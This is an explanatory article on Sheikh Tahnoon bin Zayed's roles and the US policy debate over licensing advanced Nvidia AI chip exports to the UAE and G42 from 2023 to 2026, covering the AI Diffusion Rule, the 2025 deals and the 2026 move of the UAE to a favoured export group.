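# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed and the US debate over AI chip exports to the UAE

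## US chip controls and the UAE up to January 2025

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a deputy ruler of its largest emirate, Abu Dhabi, and a brother of its president. He also chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds AI systems and the data centres they run on. The best chips for that work come from American designers, above all Nvidia, and in October 2023 the US government began requiring a licence to sell them to the UAE. Policymakers in Washington have argued ever since about how many of these chips the UAE should have, and on what terms. Supporters of the sales see the UAE as a rich partner that will commit to American technology and drop Chinese suppliers. Critics fear that the chips could end up serving China, or that they would give an autocracy too much computing power.

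### Tahnoon's offices and companies

Tahnoon became national security adviser in 2016 and chairman of International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, in April 2020, according to the biography on IHC's *Our Leadership* page. The biography also lists him as chairman of G42, the bank FAB and the state holding company ADQ. In 2024 he also chaired the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, according to *AI, Advanced Technology the Focus of Tahnoun Visit*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. He chaired the first 2025 board meeting of MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI, according to a headline on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan* page. TIME's profile *Sheik Tahnoun bin Zayed al-Nahyan* put the empire he oversees at $1.5 trillion. He still held both government posts in October 2026, when he met an American venture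 capitalist, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026).

An American official who wants a promise that chips will stay out of Chinese hands has to get it from the UAE's security establishment, which Tahnoon leads. He also chairs the company that would receive many of the chips, as well as MGX, a fund that American AI companies rely on for capital. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, counted MGX among the investors in three of the largest AI fundraisings of 2024, by OpenAI, xAI and Databricks. Tahnoon's combined roles could be seen as an advantage for Washington, since he can commit the government and the company together. They also mean that the official who would police the promise on the Emirati side chairs the business that gains from the sale.

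### What the chips do and how a licence works

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Developers need these chips to train a model, which means feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, called "weights", until its outputs become useful. They also need them to run the finished model for users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, explains why US officials chose to control chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips over several months or more, so anyone without the chips cannot produce the weights. Stolen weights can be sent anywhere instantly, whereas chips have to be physically transported.

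The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export rules. Whether an exporter needs a BIS licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An exporter that needs one applies for each sale, and BIS reviews the application with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations set a default for each kind of sale. Under a "presumption of approval", an applicant can expect a licence unless something is wrong with the deal, and under a "presumption of denial", it can expect a refusal unless there is a reason to approve. BIS can attach conditions to a licence. It also writes licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if the sale fits a published description. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi may also need permission to pass chips on to another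 country, or sometimes just to another company in the UAE.

BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance density. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16), far above both thresholds.

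The first controls on these chips, in October 2022, covered China and certain named companies. A year later BIS extended them to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. China is in D:5. The UAE was in D:4, which lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology, so each sale of the chips to the UAE now needed a licence from BIS. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. This closed the simplest way around the controls, which was for a Chinese firm to buy the chips through a subsidiary in a place like Dubai.

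### Microsoft, G42 and the diplomacy of 2024

A private deal was the first large test of what Washington would accept. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the deal's security terms, which are in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, though both governments had a say in it. Microsoft and G42 promised to obey US export law and to prevent diversion, the passing of controlled technology to people the rules are meant to exclude. A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek financial penalties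 through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts.

The companies have not released the contract. According to public reporting collected by Chavez, G42 would also check its customers' identities to keep out Chinese entities, and Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a locked area inside the data centre for the chips and model weights. G42, which had past ties to Chinese firms including Huawei, went beyond the contract's requirements by removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in various Chinese technology companies.

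In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE, with limits on who could use them and how. G42 owns the building and Microsoft runs the cloud inside it. This arrangement is a fairly strong safeguard for the chips it covers, but Chavez points out that the agreement and the approval appear to cover only the environments Microsoft runs. If G42 bought chips from someone else and ran them itself, it is not clear that any of these terms would apply.

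Tahnoon meanwhile pressed for an agreement between the two governments. In early June 2024 he spent three days in Washington, where he met his US counterpart, Jake Sullivan, other senior officials and members of Congress, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE National Security Advisor H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon Visits Washington* (2024). He also met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department licenses chip exports. The Circuit's *Sheikh Tahnoon seeks UAE-U.S. AI pact as Washington trip concludes* described her as a key figure in the Microsoft investment and quoted the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, calling the United States "our partner of choice" in AI. Al-Monitor (2024) interpreted the trip as a reset in relations and a sign that Abu Dhabi preferred the United States to China in advanced technology.

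On 23 September, Sullivan and Tahnoon issued a joint statement, which the UAE Embassy published as *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They committed their governments to work on a memorandum of understanding on AI and endorsed common principles that both presidents welcomed. The statement did not specify how many chips the UAE could receive, and the US government issued the next document that did so on its own.

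### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and the Trump administration announced that month that it was rescinding the rule, so they never had to meet its limits. The limits remain the fullest statement of how the Biden administration would have rationed chips to a country like the UAE.

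The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, then eased that requirement depending on the country. Lawyers and journalists soon described the system as three tiers, which Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, compared to first class, coach and no ticket. Tier one was the United States and 18 others: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies from these places could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Tier three was Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, which remained under the existing near-ban. Tier two was everyone else, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary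 by the law firm Perkins Coie.

The UAE was not on the tier-one list, though BIS did not single it out. To get on that list, a country needed a government that had taken measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests the country shared with the United States and its allies.

BIS set the same ceiling for each tier-two country, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. It would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached the ceiling, and refuse them after that. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the ceiling equals about 50,000 H100s. The rule does not give the H100's TPP, but its allowance for small orders confirms the conversion. The allowance was 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and 26.9 million divided by 15,824 is 1,700. Because the cap counted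 computing power, newer chips would have used it up faster. The UAE's three-year allotment would have been about 25,000 chips if each were twice as powerful as an H100.

Fifty thousand was the figure for a country that did nothing further. Several other routes led to more:

| Route | Who the limit applied to | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | The whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | about 50,000 |
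| Ordinary licences after government assurances | The whole country, 2025–2027 | up to 1.58 billion TPP | about 100,000 |
| Small orders | Each buyer, each year | 26.9 million TPP | about 1,700 |
| Approved national operator | Each company in each country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved US operator | Each company in each tier-two country | 7% of the company's AI computing power | 70,000 for a company that owns a million |

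The doubled cap was for countries whose governments assured Washington they would protect the chips. Sullivan and Tahnoon's planned memorandum might have become such an assurance, but BIS listed no countries when it published the rule, and the list was still blank in a July 2025 copy, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the cap. The seller had to ship to the final owner without using a distributor and obtain a certificate that the owner was within its yearly limit. Ten unrelated buyers in the UAE could have imported about 51,000 H100s this way over three years, as many as the cap allowed.

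The largest allowance went to data-centre operators that BIS had vetted, which the rule calls "validated end users". A company from a tier-two country, such as G42, could apply for national status. To get it, G42 would have had to pass a security review by several departments and disclose its business with government and military bodies in China and the other D:5 countries. If it had passed, it could have held 40,000 H100s in the UAE immediately and 320,000 by 2027, all outside the national cap. BIS chose these amounts to keep each operator about a year, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

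American companies could seek a "universal" status that let them build in many countries under one authorisation. Companies with this status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside tier one and no more than 7% in any single tier-two country. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 in the UAE, more than the country's entire cap. BIS counted licensed chips towards the cap, and these would not have needed individual licences.

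The UAE could have held about 490,000 H100s by 2027, nearly ten times the headline number, if it had given assurances, G42 had won national status and one American company of that size had filled its 7%. The main question for Abu Dhabi was therefore whether BIS would approve G42, a decision the rule left entirely to BIS.

Two other provisions covered ways to benefit from chips without buying them. Tier-one buyers that used the licence exception had to promise not to rent companies from outside tier one enough computing power to train a top-end model. BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers had not published the weights. An American company could still store such weights in the UAE if it met security conditions, and Emirati customers could still use the models over the internet.

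### The case for the rule and the objections

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS as undersecretary of commerce, said at an event in January 2025 that the controls were about "impeding" China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. Combs reported his remarks in *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*. The preamble to the rule cites reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, but it also describes risks beyond China. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small quantities of chips away from a few dangerous destinations. BIS had now decided that very large quantities were a concern almost anywhere, because whoever held them could train a frontier model that might help someone build weapons, attack computer networks or run mass surveillance.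 Officials also wanted each generation of models to spread in stages, so that there would be time to understand its risks first.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" written in secret without proper legislative review, and said it would restrict mainstream computing. BIS had worked on the policy with other departments for a year and invited comments until 15 May 2025, but the rule took effect before anyone could comment on it.

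An Nvidia source told Combs that countries such as the UAE would find it harder to build computing capacity for uses well short of the frontier, such as gaming, health care and scientific research. The point about gaming is weak, because BIS kept a licence exception for chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres, and widened it to everywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. A hospital or laboratory could also do a great deal with 1,700 H100s a year. The objection is stronger for a national cloud company serving all of them. It would buy tens of thousands of chips, and would soon need either a large part of the country's cap or BIS's approval as an operator.

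The UAE was one of the few countries that the AI diffusion rule's caps would affect. Defenders of the rule often argued that there were only a handful of these, since most data centres are in the United States and tier-one countries. *US chip export 'AI diffusion' rules are under the microscope* (Combs) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged the rule "likely to be a net negative" for tier-two countries with many data centres on the way. The think tank also noted that such countries could seek national status for their operators. How much this option would have helped the UAE depended on how strictly BIS judged applicants like G42, which remained unknown because the rule did not last long enough.

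Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group in Washington, argued that the rule would press countries to choose between the United States and China and might push some of them towards China. Estevez addressed a related concern, that controls speed up China's own chip industry, by saying that China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls existed. This does not answer Castro's point about third countries. The UAE's example could support either side. G42 cut its Chinese ties in 2024 while its access to American chips was uncertain, which suggests that conditions work. But the UAE still got the same default cap as tier-two countries that had made no such concessions, which might discourage other governments from making them.

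The limits also applied to American operators, and Microsoft had the most at stake in the UAE. In September 2024 the US government had treated exports to a site as safe because Microsoft controlled it. Four months later it proposed to limit how much computing power even an approved American company could put there. The two decisions are consistent only if the government was concerned about more than diversion. An American operator can keep Chinese users off the machines, but the machines are still in Abu Dhabi, and the 7% limit makes sense mainly as a limit on how much of the world's computing power any one such country should host.

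## Lobbying, the rule's rescission and the first licences in 2025

When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, companies had until 15 May to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia and Microsoft spent much of that time trying to get it withdrawn. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the rule would give China "a strategic advantage" in spreading its own AI abroad, as had happened with 5G telecoms. Nvidia warned that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. Combs reported in *White House considers lifting AI chip restrictions for the UAE* that, by the start of May, White House officials were considering replacing the rule's three tiers with agreements between governments. The UAE had been seeking such an agreement since Tahnoon's visit to Washington in 2024.

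### Tahnoon's March visit and the $1.4 trillion pledge

Tahnoon returned to Washington in March 2025 with the heads of the UAE's main sovereign wealth funds. Trump received him in the Oval Office on 18 March. He also met Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to the UAE Embassy's *Tahnoon bin Zayed concludes official visit to Washington* (2025). *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) later reported that he had come partly to press for easier access to Nvidia chips.

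After the Oval Office meeting, the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) lists the first projects. Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI joined MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and another investor in a partnership meant to raise up to $100 billion for data centres and power. ADQ announced two ventures with American partners, one worth $25 billion in energy and the other worth $1.2 billion in mining. Tahnoon was lobbying for the chips while chairing both MGX and ADQ, which supplied much of the investment the UAE was offering.

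The listed amounts total about $126 billion, or 9% of the pledge, and part of that would be other investors' money. The full pledge works out at $140 billion a year, whereas the UAE's entire stock of foreign direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023, according to the White House. (The embassy puts existing Emirati investment at $1 trillion, which presumably includes shares, bonds and other holdings that don't count as direct investment.) The pledge is therefore better understood as a target than a budget. A year later the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote in a letter quoted by The National (2026) that the framework "will stay on track".

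Hawkins and colleagues reported that the pledge helped the UAE's case for more chips. The White House did not mention chip exports when it announced the investment, but by the autumn Lutnick was openly treating the investment as a condition of chip exports.

### What Tahnoon has said in public

Tahnoon has said little in public about AI policy, and his published remarks on his March and May 2025 meetings with Americans do not mention chips or export rules. He usually posts a photograph on X with a sentence or two about the conversation. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan Engages with U.S. Tech Leaders* (2025) collects his comments on the March trip. He said he and Musk had "explored avenues for collaboration in key sectors", and he and Larry Ellison of Oracle had discussed AI's role in "driving sustainability and enhancing quality of life". The council's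 own summary, however, lists the export of AI and advanced technologies among the subjects of these meetings.

His other statements are similar. In September 2024, after an earlier conversation with Musk, he wrote that new technology could bring "significant advancements in quality of life for all", as The National's *Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi meets Elon Musk* (2024) reported. In February 2026 he met former British prime minister Tony Blair and wrote about AI's role in "enhancing government efficiency and informed decision-making", according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon meets Tony Blair to discuss AI and government efficiency* (2026).

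Tahnoon came closest to stating a policy in May 2025, when Sacks spent several days in the UAE before Trump's visit. He wrote that collaboration in advanced technologies was "a cornerstone" of economic relations between the two countries. Sacks was much more direct, writing that the United States had to be its friends' preferred partner or others would fill the gap, since American companies had the best technology but were "no longer the only game in town", according to Combs (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon meets top White House crypto and AI adviser David Sacks*. Chip companies also made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, and Sacks was now the central American figure in the talks with the UAE. Tahnoon himself has not set out what the UAE asked for, so readers have to rely on Al Otaiba, G42's executives and unnamed officials.

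### The rescission of 13 May

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the main reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

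The department announced the rescission in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, therefore says the department had "initiated" a rescission. In July 2026, the regulations still required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. BIS explained that month, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that it was enforcing the requirement only for certain destinations and buyers, essentially those that the October 2023 controls covered.

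Those controls still applied to the UAE in 2025 because it was in Country Group D:4, so the rescission helped it much less than most of tier two. Exporters no longer needed a licence to sell to ordinary buyers in Poland and Switzerland, which had also been in that tier, but they still needed one for every sale of these chips to the UAE. The tier-two cap no longer applied to the UAE, but BIS had not published any other figure for how many chips it would allow. The number now depended on negotiation and on how officials handled each application.

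The change was also less secure than a formal repeal. BIS had changed its enforcement policy by announcement, and could presumably reverse it the same way while the requirement remained in the text. BIS never issued the replacement rule, and in July 2026 its head told Congress that none was planned.

BIS published three pieces of guidance on the day of the announcement. It warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, and described ways to protect supply chains against diversion. It also warned of the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, which could happen in an Abu Dhabi data centre even if the chips never left it.

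### The May 2025 framework

The outline of a deal with the UAE had already leaked. Two sources told Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, that the two governments had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the UAE. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States.

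Hawkins and colleagues reported that G42's share over the life of the deal could equal the computing power of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. As an approved operator, G42 could have held up to 320,000 H100s in 2027, and four times that is 1.28 million, which is within the reported range. If the deal ran for three years, G42 would buy 300,000 chips. To reach the reported total, each would need the computing power of about 3.3 to 5 H100s, which is plausible for Nvidia's newer models.

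Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, with both presidents watching. It covered a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus on a 10-square-mile site, beginning with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest outside the United States, and says its computing power is reserved for the big American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". The second category may include G42's own cloud subsidiary, Core42. In a statement as chairman of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, Tahnoon called the agreement "a testament to the ongoing collaboration between our countries".

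A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, a cluster to be built inside the campus. It would take up the campus's first gigawatt, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

Developers measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, which limits how many chips they can run. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation on sale in 2025, with a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need about 70,000 chips, the full gigawatt 350,000 and the whole campus 1.75 million. The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would allow 1.5 million over three years, about as many as the announced campus would need.

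In return, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This commitment is looser than the condition in the draft, since the UAE could meet it by lending money to someone else's project. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and to prevent diversion. Al Otaiba said that Emirati organisations buying the chips would work within a "Regulated Technology Environment", with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight from both governments.

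The official announcements did not state how many chips the UAE would get, what the security requirements were, or when the matching investments were due. Freifeld's sources had expected a working group to settle the security terms and the definition of an advanced chip. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* gave the two governments 30 days to set up a group to implement the agreement and monitor progress. Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed had announced a campus before their officials agreed the terms for supplying it with chips, and the officials argued over those terms for the next several months.

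### Why shipments stalled

Opposition inside the US government was growing before the signing, according to one of Freifeld's sources. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by the financial news site investingLive, reported that by July some officials were holding up the deal because they feared the chips could end up in Chinese hands, and that it looked likely to stay on hold unless the UAE accepted revised terms. Some Pentagon officials had doubted since the Biden years that G42 would fully separate from China, despite the UAE's assurances.

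The Emirati investments became the second obstacle. In early October the Journal reported that they had yet to materialise and that Lutnick wanted them finalised before he approved exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Sacks were frustrated, according to investingLive's *Nvidia’s UAE chip deal stalls over US investment demands and China concerns* (2025). Some people involved privately blamed Lutnick for the delay. A White House spokesman replied that Lutnick and Sacks were both "working diligently to get deals done", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*.

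The public reporting does not establish which obstacle mattered more. Audits and customer checks can reduce the risk that a Chinese company gets to use the chips, but a data centre in Texas does not. If security had been the only concern, officials would have had no reason to wait for the investments. Lutnick's condition makes more sense as a way to secure the investment pledged in March while the United States could still withhold the chips. *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute that autumn, pointed out that adding investment conditions to licences would make already costly Gulf projects more expensive. It predicted resistance in Washington from people in both parties who worried about Chinese influence in the Gulf, and from "America First" officials who saw little reason to speed up another country's AI industry.

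### The first licences

The stalemate ended first for American companies. The Commerce Department approved Microsoft's licences in September, and Microsoft announced them in early November. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that BIS issued licences around the start of October for American customers, including Oracle, to use several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in the UAE. These were the first known licences under the May agreement. The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* reports that they followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. Lutnick therefore seems to have got at least part of what he wanted.

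G42 got nothing in this round, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* notes. The 500,000 chips in that article's headline were the annual quota in the May plan, not the amount BIS had licensed. Reuters later valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, in a report carried by KFGO. At that price, even $5 billion would buy only about 175,000 chips.

Microsoft disclosed more than the others. It said that licences from the Biden years had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and that the new ones covered the equivalent of 60,400 more. The approval would nearly quadruple its capacity in the country. These figures measure computing power. Microsoft would ship GB300s, a Blackwell model many times more powerful than the A100, so it would need far fewer than 60,400 chips.

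Smith said that Microsoft had to meet "stringent cyber security, physical security and other security requirements", according to Firstpost's *US allows Microsoft to export Nvidia AI chip to UAE* (2025). He expected to apply for more licences within six to twelve months, the same article reported. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* reported that, when asked whether G42 would get direct access to the best American chips, he said he thought that would be "part of G42's future".

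On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington that week. By then, an investment vehicle backed by Tahnoon had reportedly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family.

The autumn approvals were given in three different units, so the last column below converts them to H100s. It uses BIS's TPP measure for Microsoft's A100s and, for the GB300s, the ratio of about 3.3 to 5 H100s per chip implied by the May reports.

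| Approval in 2025 | Who would use the chips | Amount announced or reported | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| Around the start of October | Oracle and other US companies | Several billion dollars' worth | Not disclosed |
| 19 November | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 117,000 to 175,000 |

G42's authorisation was at least six times the size of Microsoft's and more than double the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE by default over three years.

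Both approvals in November depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. When BIS announced the decision, it was still "engaging" with the companies about these requirements, and it said it would monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The department did not publish the requirements, and the Middle East Institute later urged it to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether G42 had to accept terms like those in its contract with Microsoft, such as checks on customers' identities or a locked area for the chips. This matters more for G42 than for Microsoft or Oracle, because there would not necessarily be an American operator between the chips and the Emirati state.

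G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, responded by promising that "what we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US". Al Otaiba credited "sustained engagement between both governments", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*.

The November authorisation still left G42 well short of its plan. The company had sought 100,000 chips a year from 2025 and was now allowed to buy up to 35,000, about a third of one year's supply or 12% of three years'. According to an estimate in Just Security, 35,000 chips would fill 100 megawatts of capacity, half of what Stargate UAE planned to open in 2026. Only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached G42 by July 2026, when BIS stopped requiring licences for its purchases.

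## Licence-free access and the conflict-of-interest dispute in 2026

At the start of 2026 G42 could import up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips under a Commerce Department authorisation from the previous November. In February Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let US officials confirm that nobody was using its UAE clusters in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The State Department was more cautious after officials from both countries met on 26 March, saying that G42 already had a "Regulated Technology Environment" in operation but that the company and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks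 After Joint Meeting* (2026).

On 10 July BIS stopped requiring licences for G42's chips. The rule took effect the same day without a public comment period, as US export control law allows.

### How the July rule works

BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles, to A:5, the most favoured group. A:5 also includes NATO countries and other close allies, but not Israel or Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of the group that does not belong to the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls.

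Exporters to most A:5 countries can use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to ship many military, space and dual-use goods without a licence, as long as they meet conditions on certification and record-keeping. For the UAE, BIS restricted the exception to recipients on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export rules.

BIS also had to write a special provision for AI chips. It had required a licence for chip sales to the UAE because the country was in Country Group D:4, so moving it to A:5 would have ended the requirement for ordinary buyers there. BIS therefore stated in the Federal Register that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, and it kept a similar one for less powerful AI chips. A sale is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved-entity list.

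| On the list | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, which would still need a licence to import AI chips, as would a private bank or hospital in Dubai. Some press accounts missed this, including TNW's, which described the UAE's reward as "licence-free purchasing of Nvidia and AMD hardware". That is true only of the buyers on the list. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises clients that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE.

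In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because the list includes G42 and most of the American companies likely to build large data centres in the country. The Emirati armed forces are also on the list and are approved with no end date. BIS did not limit how many chips anyone on the list can buy, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped G42's purchases even if it were an approved operator.

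Exporters must still obey the general prohibitions in Part 744 of the export rules, which require a licence for certain end uses and end users, whoever the buyer is. But BIS will no longer examine each sale to a listed buyer in advance. BIS estimates that the rule will save exporters about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Each application also gave sceptical officials a chance to object, and a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would now be no room for debate within the administration. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, complained of "inaccurate" commentary and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

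Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. The departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no formal role. Their exclusion could be significant because some of the strongest doubts about G42 had come from the Pentagon.

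MGX, the investment fund Tahnoon chairs, is not on the list. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. It said this about no other company. The statement is in the rule's preamble, so it does not change the regulations, and Morgan Lewis advises exporters to assume MGX's purchases still need a licence.

### The April 2027 deadline

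G42 and Core42 will drop off the list automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS says in the preamble that if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply through the 30-day process to keep their approval. BIS does not define the phrase, which could refer to where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it.

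BIS's other rules suggest that opening an American subsidiary might not be enough. BIS describes the eight American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", and it looks at where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered to decide whether its China restrictions apply. If BIS used the same test for G42, the parent company would have to move its headquarters to the United States or come under an American owner.

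According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new entity in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42 but do not control it.

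TNW slightly overstates its case in arguing that American ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. G42 can also apply to stay on the list, and BIS could remove even an American-owned company by amending the rule. A sale would probably still give G42 more security than a temporary approval, which matters because its planned data centres will take years to build. Tahnoon could also lose control of G42 in a sale, which would reduce the conflict between his role as the UAE's security chief and his interest in the company buying the chips.

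### BIS's reasons for the change

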